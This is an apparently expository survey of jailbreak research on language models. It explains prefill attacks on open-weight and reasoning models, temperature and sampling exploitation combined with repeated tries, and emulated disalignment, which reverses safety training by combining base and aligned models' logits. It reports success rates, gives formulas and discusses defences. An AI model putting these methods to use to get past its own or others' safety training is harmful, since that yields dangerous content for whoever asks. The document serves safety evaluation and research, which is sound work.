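Without an attack, the classifier Llama Guard rated none of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers harmful. It rated about 20% harmful when the answer was made to start with a sentence of agreement, and 66% under the priming attack, which uses a longer opening. For the 13-billion-parameter version, these rates were 23% and 51%. Llama-2's training therefore still gave some protection after an opening sentence of agreement. Vicuna's training gave very little, since the rate was 85% at both model sizes with the sentence of agreement alone, and the longer opening hardly changed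 it.

One of the researchers also labelled the Llama-2-7B answers by hand and judged 35% harmful after agreement alone and 91% after the priming attack, far more than Llama Guard did. The researcher counted an answer as harmful if any substantial part of it was, even if the model then backtracked. The team believed that Llama Guard gave too much weight to apologetic phrases.

Qi and colleagues found that the success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more of a harmful answer. A longer opening makes a refusal less natural, but it also leaves less of the harmful answer for the model to provide, and either effect could explain the rise. Success with a long opening shows that a model will extend harmful text, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have produced such text after an opening that only agreed to the request.

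The effect also varies greatly between models. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that one fixed opening succeeded on 91% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Fifty open-weight models

These studies each covered a handful of models and a few kinds of opening. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Its main test set was ClearHarm, which contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

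For each request, a model with its refusals removed wrote most of the openings, in five variants per strategy, so each target model received 115 prefilled attempts per request. Two automatic judges read the request and the target model's continuation, but not the supplied opening. One rated how much the text would help someone cause harm, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the other returned only 0 or 1. The researchers used the lower score and counted an attempt as successful if that score was at least 0.8.

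They summarised the results in two ways. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For a set of requests $\mathcal R$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_a\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}S(r,a),\qquad
\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_a S(r,a).$$

The best-strategy rate is the share of requests answered using the single strategy that did best overall. The any-strategy rate is the share for which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded, so it can never be lower than the best-strategy rate.

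Some of these attempts might have succeeded without prefilling, because a model that usually refuses may occasionally comply. The researchers therefore also sent every request 115 times with no opening supplied. For the any-strategy comparison, they counted a request as successful if any of the 115 answers was harmful. For the best-strategy comparison, they split the answers into 23 groups of five and took the group with the highest success rate.

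The table shows results for six large models. The GPT-OSS-120B figures come from a setting where the model gave its final answer without reasoning first.

| Model | Best group of five, no prefilling | Best strategy, prefilled | Any of 115, no prefilling | Any strategy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
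| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

Five of the six models gave harmful answers to at least 74% of the requests under the best single strategy, and to nearly all of them when every strategy was tried. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted much better, but with prefilling, at least one strategy still got harmful answers to three quarters of the 179 requests, up from one request without prefilling. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 more varied requests, these models gave harmful answers to between 42% and 86% of requests under the best strategy, and to between 80% and 97% when every strategy was tried.

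The opening's subject mattered more than whether it agreed to help. Averaged over the six models, generic agreements succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and agreements that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. The three best strategies, which invoked some kind of authority or began the requested text, averaged 67–74%. Openings that garbled the text generally did poorly. These results would be expected if the model is continuing a document, because naming a topic gives it more information about what should come next. Similarly, Kwon found that after an agreeable opening that announced something harmless, the model produced no harmful instructions, even though the request was still harmful.

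Larger models were generally no more robust. Most any-strategy rates were too close to 100% to show much difference, but the best-strategy rates support the same conclusion. The table gives the best-strategy rates for Llama 3.1, including the base versions.

| Llama 3.1 | Base, no prefilling | Base, prefilled | Aligned, no prefilling | Aligned, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42.5% | 88.3% | 67.0% | 93.3% |
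| 70B | 47.5% | 89.4% | 36.3% | 93.3% |
| 405B | 53.6% | 89.9% | 23.5% | 91.1% |

Without prefilling, the larger aligned models gave harmful answers much less often than the smallest one, but prefilling almost eliminated that advantage. Among the thinking versions of Qwen3-2507, the largest model was the most vulnerable, with a best-strategy rate of 43% compared with 26% for the smallest.

With prefilling, the aligned Llama models and their base versions gave harmful answers about equally often, and far more often than the base versions did without it. The prefilled opening therefore did more than cancel the safety training, because it also led models that had never had that training to give fuller harmful answers. The similar rates are only weak evidence that the aligned and base models' probabilities match, since both rates are near the top of the scale.

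### What the success rates count

The any-strategy rate applies to an attacker who can make 115 attempts and recognise a success. Someone running an open-weight model at home can easily make that many attempts, but the rate is a poor guide to how likely a single attempt is to succeed. An average chance of about 1.2% per attempt would be enough to reach 75% over 115 independent attempts.

The best-strategy rate also counts a request as a success if any of five attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a rate of 90% could mean that a single attempt succeeds as little as 37% of the time on average. The researchers also chose the best strategy after seeing the results, which slightly favours the attack.

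A baseline with the same number of attempts but no prefilling shows how much of the any-strategy rate comes from repetition. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to 9% of requests across 115 attempts without prefilling and to all of them across 115 attempts with it, so repetition cannot explain the difference. For some older models, repetition explains nearly all of the rate: aligned Llama-3.1-8B reached 93% without prefilling and 98% with it.

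The baseline matches the number of attempts but not their variety. The plain attempts repeated the same request, so their answers differed only through random sampling, while the prefilled attempts used 115 different texts. A stricter control would have compared the prefilled attempts with 115 rewordings of the request, or with openings that did not encourage compliance. For gaps as large as Kimi's, this control would probably reduce the measured effect without removing it.

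Subtracting the baseline can make a model that rarely refuses look robust. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which reuses the FAR.AI strategy types, defines the effect of prefilling as the compliance rate with an opening minus the rate without one. By that kind of measure, Llama-3.1-8B would have an any-strategy effect of only 5 points, because it complied so readily without prefilling. Readers therefore need to see both rates as well as the difference.

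Counting the lower of two judges' scores was meant to be cautious, and it made little difference for most models but a large one for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best strategy against that model succeeded on 88% of requests under one judge and 97% under the other, but the best rate was 32% when both judges had to count the same answer as a success. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the figures were 89%, 99% and 87%. Much of the thinking model's apparent robustness therefore depends on the scoring rule. The judges may have disagreed because its outputs often mix harmful reasoning with a final refusal, but this can't be confirmed from the published rates.

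### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer, and an attacker can insert text in either place. Struppek and colleagues put most of their prefills at the start of the reasoning. In successful attacks on the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the reasoning typically contained almost all the harmful content, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained well-organised instructions or code. That makes sense for an open-weight model, whose user can read all its output, but a service that displayed only the final answer would often have shown a refusal.

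Reasoning substantially protected some models. When the openings were placed in the reasoning, the any-strategy rate for GPT-OSS-120B was 25%, and the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When it had to answer without reasoning, the rate was 100%. For Qwen3-14B, the best-strategy rate was 55% with openings in the reasoning and 89% when the openings came after an empty reasoning stage. Its prefilled base version also scored 89%.

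Struppek and colleagues weakened that protection by writing openings tailored to two of the more resistant models. The success rate on GPT-OSS-120B rose from 17% with the best general strategy in the reasoning to 92%, and the rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking rose from 32% to 55%.

Inserted reasoning can also lead reasoning models to give safer answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about a harmful request and had another model continue from them. A judge rated only the final answer, so harmful reasoning followed by a refusal counted as safe.

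The safest of five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave safe answers to 72% of requests. This rate fell to 35% when the model continued from the least safe model's reasoning. It was 74% when the model continued from its own reasoning, so inserting text did not by itself cause the drop. The least safe model's rate rose from 14% to 51% when it continued from the safest model's reasoning.

Peng and colleagues found the same pattern outside safety. After flawed reasoning, the models made more mistakes in mathematics and refused more harmless requests. This supports the ordinary-continuation explanation, because a weakness specific to safety training would not affect mathematics.

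Inserting harmful reasoning does not always produce a harmful answer. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested three recent hosted models and found that harmful reasoning alone had almost no effect. Adding a short opening for the answer as well raised the success rate to as much as 99% on some models. One explanation is that inserted reasoning still leaves the model to choose the first word of its answer, where its training to refuse is strongest. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt, even when given both the reasoning and the opening.

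Brůna and colleagues suggest that this resistance may be related to prefill awareness, the ability to notice inserted text. Wang and colleagues, who tested this ability at the UK AI Security Institute, found that models often drift back towards their usual answer without reporting the insertion. A low success rate under prefilling may therefore reflect a reaction to inserted text rather than an ability to recover from a harmful opening the model wrote itself.

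### The quality of the answers

Vega and colleagues noticed in 2023 that some successful attacks produced only very general information, some of which may have been wrong. They measured compliance and left the quality of the answers to later work.

Struppek and colleagues approached the question indirectly by prefilling answers to harmless mathematics and science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B without its reasoning stage, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all strategies. The any-strategy rate of 100% came from this same setting. Most of the drop seems to come from the missing reasoning, since a tailored opening that left the reasoning in place lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy in mathematics under most strategies.

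The researchers also compared prefilled models with "abliterated" ones, whose weights were edited to remove refusals. For each request, they took the most helpful successful answer from each and had GPT-5.2 choose the clearer, more complete and more detailed one. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled answer 87% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, but it chose the abliterated model's answer 86% of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Successful prefills on the two Qwen3-Next models therefore tended to produce less than the same models could provide with their refusals removed. The comparison used only the best answers, and GPT-5.2 did not check whether they were correct.

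Nobody in the study checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required specialists in dangerous subjects. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be largely correct, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That is plausible for the requests they used, which mostly asked for general information and needed little reasoning. It is less certain for technical requests that need several steps of reasoning, especially when the attack succeeds by removing the model's reasoning stage.

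## Sampling the same model differently or many times

Prefilling works because the attacker chooses the opening of the answer. The model can also produce an unusual opening by chance, without the user editing the request or the answer. Changing the sampling settings can make such an opening more likely, and repeating the request gives it more chances to appear.

### How the settings affect a refusal

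Since temperature $T$ divides the logits, the odds between two tokens are

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}=e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}.$$

Suppose the answer to a harmful request can start with one of three tokens. The token that begins a refusal has a logit of 6, the one that begins a compliant answer has 2, and the one that begins anything else has 1.

| Temperature | Refusal | Compliance | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
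| 0.5 | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds between two tokens. The odds of refusal over compliance fall from about 55 to 1 at temperature 1 to about 7 to 1 at temperature 2. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so greedy decoding would pick the refusal every time.

Top-p and top-k then remove unlikely tokens and rescale the rest. At temperature 1, top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ keeps only the refusal token, which has more than 90% of the probability, so the model can never open with compliance, however often the user asks. At temperature 2, the same setting keeps the two most likely tokens, and the compliant one has an 11.9% chance of being sampled. Top-k sampling with $k=2$ keeps the compliant token at either temperature, because it always keeps the two most likely tokens,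 whatever their probabilities.

Real gaps can be much larger than in this example. Even at temperature 2, the median gap that Li and Liu measured for Llama-3.2-1B gives odds of about 570 to 1. A high temperature also flattens the predictions for every later token, so the answer can become incoherent. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small aligned models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that less coherent answers may explain this.

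### The generation-exploitation study

Huang, Gupta and colleagues described the best-known attack of this type in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They varied the decoding settings of aligned open-weight models without changing the wording of the requests. Their benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, has 100 harmful questions in ten categories, which include fraud, hacking and defamation according to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024).

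According to Chouldechova and colleagues, who repeated part of the study, Huang's team sampled eight answers to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and a separate classifier labelled it as harmful or harmless. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, this attack succeeded for 89% of requests. The leading prompt-optimisation method, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, succeeded for 31%, but with only one answer per request.

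Qi and colleagues also ran the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model gave harmful answers to 84.3% of MaliciousInstruct prompts and 54.9% of HEx-PHI prompts, compared with none without an attack.

The method also took little computation. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that it needs at least about ten runs of the model to succeed. They estimate that optimised prompts need about 1,000 runs, plus about 100 rounds of gradient calculations, which take more computation. The full search of 392 answers takes far more than ten runs.

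According to Zhao and colleagues, Huang's team reported no successes when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, was in place. The attack therefore depended on more than the decoding settings, and its high success rates are for models without one of their usual protections.

Many of the answers may also have been only slightly harmful. When Zhao's team tried the best temperature, top-k and top-p settings separately on two larger Llama-2 models, they counted successes on 61–99% of requests. For the 70-billion-parameter model under the best top-k setting, the success rate on one benchmark was 62%, but GPT-4's average harm rating was 1.13, compared with 1.00 for the model's ordinary answers.

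### Settings or repetition

The original comparison changed the settings and the number of answers at the same time. To separate the two effects, Chouldechova's team drew 49 answers to each MaliciousInstruct question under each of the 49 settings, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of questions with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, $k$ and $p$.

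These results are consistent because higher temperatures spread success across more questions. Many questions that had often produced harmful answers did so less often, while others went from almost never to occasionally. Suppose that at a low temperature two questions in ten always produce a harmful answer and the other eight never do. The average success rate is 20%, and the share of questions with at least one success stays at 20% however many tries each gets. If a higher temperature changes the rates to 80% for the two and 5% for the eight, the average is still 20%, but after 49 tries per question about 94% of the questions will have produced at least one harmful answer.

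The replication therefore contradicts the idea that some settings make a typical answer much less safe. The attack was strong because it combined settings that increase randomness with many tries. Chouldechova's team also took 160 unaltered requests from another study, sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 2, and counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. That study's best attack on the same model had scored 88%, under a different judge. However, the team found that complying with many of the 160 requests would not break any reasonable usage policy.

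### How risk grows with the number of tries

If one answer is harmful with probability $p$, then $n$ independent answers are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$, which gives the formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ and $n=100$, this is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$. An even chance takes 69 tries. When the settings also vary, each setting $s$ has its own probability $p_s$ and number of tries $m_s$, and the formula becomes

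$$1-\prod_s(1-p_s)^{m_s}.$$

A search over settings can therefore succeed even if only one of them produces harmful answers. If 48 of 49 settings never produced a harmful answer and the last did so 20% of the time, sampling eight times at each setting would produce at least one harmful answer 83% of the time.

The tries are independent if each one starts a new conversation with the same request and new random numbers. They are not independent if greedy decoding or a reused random seed returns the same answer each time, or if the user asks again in the same chat, where the model also reads its earlier refusal. They are also not independent if an attacker adjusts each request in response to the last answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that near-duplicate attempts, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves.

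Even with independent tries, the formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose one request in 100 always gets a harmful answer and the others never do. The average rate is 1%, but 100 tries per request still succeed on only 1% of the requests. When rates differ between requests, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of requests that will succeed, because the formula's result rises more slowly as $p$ increases.

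Differences between requests also explain how attack success grows with repeated tries. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over requests, this chance fell much more slowly for most of the models, following a power law.

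The slow improvement comes from requests with tiny success rates. If the share of requests with success rate $p$ behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ near zero, the average chance of still having failed after $n$ tries is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^n f(p)\,dp\;\approx\;\int_0^\infty e^{-np}\,C\,p^{b-1}\,dp\;=\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b},$$

where $f(p)$ is the distribution of success rates and $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends on $b$. With $b=0.5$, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Llama 3 8B gave way faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries, leaving no group of very resistant ones. These data come from an attack that also altered the prompt at random on each try, so they do not measure the effect of resampling alone.

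### Repeating an unchanged request

Nguyen and colleagues measured that effect more directly by sending 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each. They used the default temperature of 0.8 in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one answer per request, none of their three judges had counted a success. With 100, the language-model judge counted at least one success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers without fixed criteria and put the figure at about 42%.

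A judge that only looked for refusal phrases reported a 100% attack success rate, partly because it counted incoherent answers as successes. Repeated sampling creates more chances for the judge to make a mistake, as well as more chances for the model to fail. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 tries each. This problem is worst at high temperatures, where garbled answers are more common.

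Newer models vary widely in how well they resist repeated sampling. In FAR.AI's baseline without prefilling, repeated sampling alone got Llama-3.1-8B to comply with most requests, but Qwen3-Next Thinking with almost none.

Random sampling can miss harmful answers that a deliberate search would find. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search program called BOA. It samples normally at first, then explores less likely openings, using a judge to choose which partial answers to continue. On Llama-3.1-8B with its default settings, BOA found harmful answers to 24.2% of 128 requests, compared with 11.7% for plain sampling after processing the same number of tokens.

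When Lin, Suri and colleagues switched from the default top-p sampling to top-k, BOA's success rate rose above 90%. It succeeded on 30 requests for which it had found nothing under the default settings. They take this as support for Huang's team's hypothesis that safety training overfits to default settings. Truncation could explain much of the difference more simply, since top-p removes rare openings that top-k keeps, even though the model's logits are the same under both.

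BOA accepts a harmful answer if it is at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical answer of the same length. Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so meeting this threshold does not mean that the harmful answer would appear once in 10,000 tries, and BOA's rates do not show how many tries a user should expect to need.

### What the aligned model already contained

These experiments use only the aligned model's logits, without inserted text or another model's probabilities. At temperature 1 without truncation, answers come from the model's unmodified distribution, while other settings reshape it. The aligned model could therefore already write any harmful answer obtained this way.

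Getting a harmful answer through repeated sampling means little by itself, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any text is possible. The stronger finding is that harmful answers appear within tens or hundreds of tries. Nguyen and colleagues' results at an ordinary temperature are better evidence of this than successes at temperature 2, which makes the token probabilities considerably more even. Their results suggest that training made harmful answers improbable but not impossible, though they don't show how much incoherent text contributed.

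Qi and colleagues attribute such answers to shallow safety alignment, since random sampling can produce an opening that isn't a refusal. The model in the earlier example opens compliantly once in 1,000 answers, and each try has a 0.07% chance of success, so 1,000 tries have about a 50% chance of at least one success. If a higher temperature made compliant openings 50 times as common without degrading the rest of the text, 100 tries would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

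Further training can reduce these risks. Qi's team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful opening, and the decoding attack's success rate fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct and from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. This fits their explanation, although about half of the safety examples were refusals with no harmful opening, which may also have made compliant openings rarer. BOA's success rate was only 0% under default settings and 2.3% under top-k against a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations while teaching it to behave safely.

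### Why one answer per request is too few

A safety test that samples one answer per request can easily miss failures this rare. If all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' requests had the same failure rate, a 50% attack success rate after 100 tries would imply that about 0.7% of answers fail. A test with one answer to each request would then find no failures 71% of the time. Greedy decoding can hide such failures completely because it always picks the most likely next token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a request that looks safe under greedy decoding but produces a harmful answer 1% of the time when sampled, so about 15% of sets of 16 tries would include a harmful answer.

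Larsen tested 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict on the response changed between refusal, partial help and compliance. Requests about copyrighted text were by far the least stable, which suggests that much of the variation comes from cases where the rules are unclear. Even at temperature 0, verdicts changed for 5–12% of requests, probably because of small differences in hardware arithmetic and inconsistent judging.

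For Llama-3.1-8B, the verdict from one answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time, and Larsen recommends sampling up to ten answers per request when combining temperatures. That may be enough to establish how a model usually responds, but an attacker needs only one failure. If a model fails 1% of the time on a request, ten answers would include a failure less than 10% of the time.

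If $n$ independent answers to a request are all harmless, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, since $(1-3/n)^n\approx e^{-3}\approx 5\%$. Showing at this confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless answers. A single harmless answer is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. A provider can lower the risk by removing users' control over temperature and top-p, but users can still resend the same request.

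## Reversing safety training by contrasting a base model with its aligned version

Prefilling and repeated sampling use only the aligned model, but emulated disalignment (Zhou et al., 2024) also runs the base model. At each step, both models receive the request and the answer so far. The attacker then combines their next-token probabilities to raise the probability of tokens that safety training made less likely, and samples the next token from the result.

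### From a trained model back to its reward

The method starts from the reinforcement learning objective with its KL penalty, which $\beta$ scales. If the reference model is the base model, the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's probability under the base model is multiplied by the exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To check that this is the optimum, solve the equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

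$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every model the developer might choose. The divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

If the aligned model is this optimum, the same equation gives its reward:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\ln Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the request but not the answer, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same request. Anyone with both models can therefore work out which answers the training rewarded, and by how much, without access to the developer's reward model.

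Zhou and colleagues took this step from emulated fine-tuning, which *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced for benign purposes. The method imitates the effect of fine-tuning by adding the log ratio of a fine-tuned model and its base to a base model's log-probabilities. Mitchell's team mixed the log ratios of a model trained to be helpful and one trained to be harmless, which let them adjust the balance between the two qualities without retraining. They also applied the log ratio from a pair of small models to a larger model.

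Mitchell and colleagues point out that the equation holds for any fine-tuned model, including one never trained with reinforcement learning. If the reward is defined as the log ratio, the fine-tuned model is the optimum by construction. The method therefore applies widely, but the recovered reward covers every difference between the two models. For a typical chat model, these include its tone, format and habit of following instructions, as well as its refusals.

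Zhou and colleagues checked whether the recovered reward tracks safety. They took harmful requests from a public preference dataset and computed the log ratio for each request's safe answer, its harmful answer and a harmful answer to a different request. Safe answers scored higher than harmful ones in every model family they plotted. But the plots cover only the lowest 15% of scores, so they do not show how well the reward separates typical answers.

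### Turning the reward around

The attack keeps the KL penalty and reverses the sign of the reward. The target is the model that maximises $-a\,r/\beta$ on average, minus its divergence from the base model, where the positive number $a$ sets the strength of the reversal. The solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi_a(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{-a}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+a}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)^{a}}.$$

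Applied to single tokens, this means combining the two models' logits as $(1+a)\,z_{\text{base}}-a\,z_{\text{align}}$ and taking the softmax.

The formula gives the aligned model at $a=-1$, the base model at $a=0$, and a blend of the two in between. Values above 0 go past the base model, in the direction opposite to safety training. The table applies the formula to the three-token example used earlier to illustrate KL divergence.

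| $a$ | Refuse | Comply | Other | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.002 | past the aligned model |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | aligned model |
| −0.5 | 0.602 | 0.224 | 0.174 | halfway |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | base model |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.731 | 0.263 | past the base model |

The odds of refusal against compliance are 18 to 1 in the aligned model and 0.4 to 1 in the base model, so safety training multiplied them by 45. Setting $a=1$ divides the base model's odds by another 45, to about 1 to 112. The unnormalised weights are $0.2^2/0.9=0.044$ for refusing, $0.5^2/0.05=5$ for complying and $0.3^2/0.05=1.8$ for anything else, and dividing each by their total of 6.84 gives the probabilities. Refusals fall from one request in five under the base model to fewer than one in a hundred under the contrast.

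An attacker who has the base model doesn't need the contrast to recover it, because $a=0$ gives the base model. The contrast can also produce a model that is less inclined to refuse than the base model, and that may not match any model a developer has trained.

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed to help developers choose $\beta$ without training a new model for each value. They proved that the optimal models for different values of $\beta$ are all blends of the reference model and one aligned model. Giving the aligned model more weight changed the answer to a request about credit card fraud from instructions to a warning. When they went far past the aligned model, the warning started to lose its spacing and grammar.

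Too large an $a$ does similar damage in the other direction, because the contrast boosts any token to which the aligned model gives almost no probability, whether or not the token is harmful. Suppose the base model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.001 and the aligned model gives it 0.000001. At $a=1$ the token's weight is $0.001^2/0.000001=1$, which gives it a probability of about 13% in the example above. At $a=3$ its probability is close to 100%.

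### Why sampling token by token is only an approximation

The formula for $\pi_a$ applies to whole answers. Using it exactly requires computing the ratio for every possible answer to find the total, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible sequences of even two tokens. Mitchell's, Zhou's and Liu's teams instead applied the formula one token at a time, rescaling the probabilities at each step.

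The two versions can give different results because the exact probability of a token also depends on what could follow it. Suppose answers are two tokens long and both models give A and B a 50% chance each as the first token. After A, the models assign identical probabilities to the second token. After B, the base model gives a harmful ending a probability of 50% and the aligned model gives it 10%. With $a=1$, the whole-answer formula gives the harmful answer a probability of 66%, partly because it makes B more likely as the first token. The token-by-token version leaves A and B at 50% each because the models do not differ at the first token, so the harmful answer gets only 45%.

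If the models differ only in the opening and agree on everything afterwards, later tokens cannot change the relative weight of the openings, so the approximation is exact. Shallow safety alignment is therefore the easiest case for this attack. Training that changes predictions throughout an answer should make the approximation less accurate. For blends between a reference and an aligned model, Liu and colleagues found that token-by-token sampling behaved much like a model retrained with the corresponding $\beta$. This supports using the approximation between the two models, but it is weaker evidence for extrapolating past the base model.

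### The experiments on open-weight models

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-1 with Vicuna, Llama-2 with its chat version, Mistral with its instruction-tuned version, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca already followed instructions but had no safety training, and Beaver is Alpaca with that training added. They took 200 harmless and 200 harmful queries from each of three public datasets. They scored the answers automatically with OpenAI's moderation tool, which processes only the answer, and Llama Guard, which also processes the query.

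The full method contrasted the base model, given a system prompt telling it to be malicious, with the aligned model under its default prompt. The researchers compared this method with three simpler ones. The first used the malicious prompt on the base model alone, and the second used it on the aligned model alone. The third needed no aligned model because it contrasted the base model under the malicious prompt with the base model under a prompt asking for safe answers.

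The table gives the share of answers judged harmful, averaged over all the queries and both judges.

| Pair | Base model, prompted | Aligned model, prompted | Contrast using base model only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5% | 5.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 | 21.3% | 2.1% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 11.1% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

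The full method had the highest harmful rate in 43 of 48 comparisons, which covered every combination of four model families, three datasets, two kinds of query and two judges. All five exceptions were on harmful queries scored by OpenAI's tool. The full method's average harmful rate was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of the prompted base model.

These averages combine harmful and harmless queries, and much of the increase came from the harmless ones. For Llama-2, the full method raised the harmful rate from about 32% to 46% on harmful queries and from about 11% to 28% on harmless ones. Reversing a safety reward should not by itself make a model answer an innocent question harmfully. Zhou's team explain that the malicious prompt tends to produce a few hostile words early in the answer, and the rest continues from them, much as it would after a harmful prefill.

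The type of harm also differs from that in the prefilling studies. Both judges flag hateful and harassing language, and one published example is an abusive reply to a question about Thanksgiving turkeys. A high harmful rate here shows that the contrast produces offensive or disallowed text, but gives little information about whether the method helps anyone carry out a dangerous task. It also cannot be compared with the rates at which prefilled models gave instructions.

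As $a$ increased, the harmful rate rose and then fell. In the published examples, the answers became repetitive and then broke down into strings of symbols, which the judges did not count as harmful. The same rise and fall appeared in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Alpaca tolerated a much stronger contrast than the other families and had the highest harmful rate. Zhou's team attribute this to its instruction training, which makes the model harder to push into incoherence. Alpaca may also benefit from differing from Beaver mainly in safety. For the other three pairs, moving away from the aligned model also reduces conversational ability, so the attacker can't use as strong a contrast before the text becomes incoherent.

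### What the aligned model contributes

Comparing the two contrasts shows how much of the increase depends on the aligned model. For Llama-2, contrasting two prompts on the base model added 6.7 percentage points to the prompted base model's rate, and using the aligned model added 9.0 more, a little over half of the total gain. The aligned model's share was 86% for Mistral, 45% for Llama-1 and 33% for Alpaca.

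A weak safety prompt might have made the base-only contrast perform worse, so the researchers gave the safe side of that contrast five examples of good answers written by GPT-4. This helped only slightly, and the result stayed far below that of the full method. Safety training had evidently changed the model's probabilities in ways that a prompt with a few examples did not reproduce.

However, an attacker could get harmful answers just as often without the aligned model. When Zhou's team put five harmful example answers in the base model's prompt, it produced harmful answers as often as the full method did without examples. The examples came from the full method's output, but a person could have written similar ones. Adding them to the full method raised its rate of harmful answers, so the aligned model still contributed.

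The base and aligned models did not have to come from the same family either. Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so the researchers could pair each base model with each aligned one, using the same $a$ for every pair.

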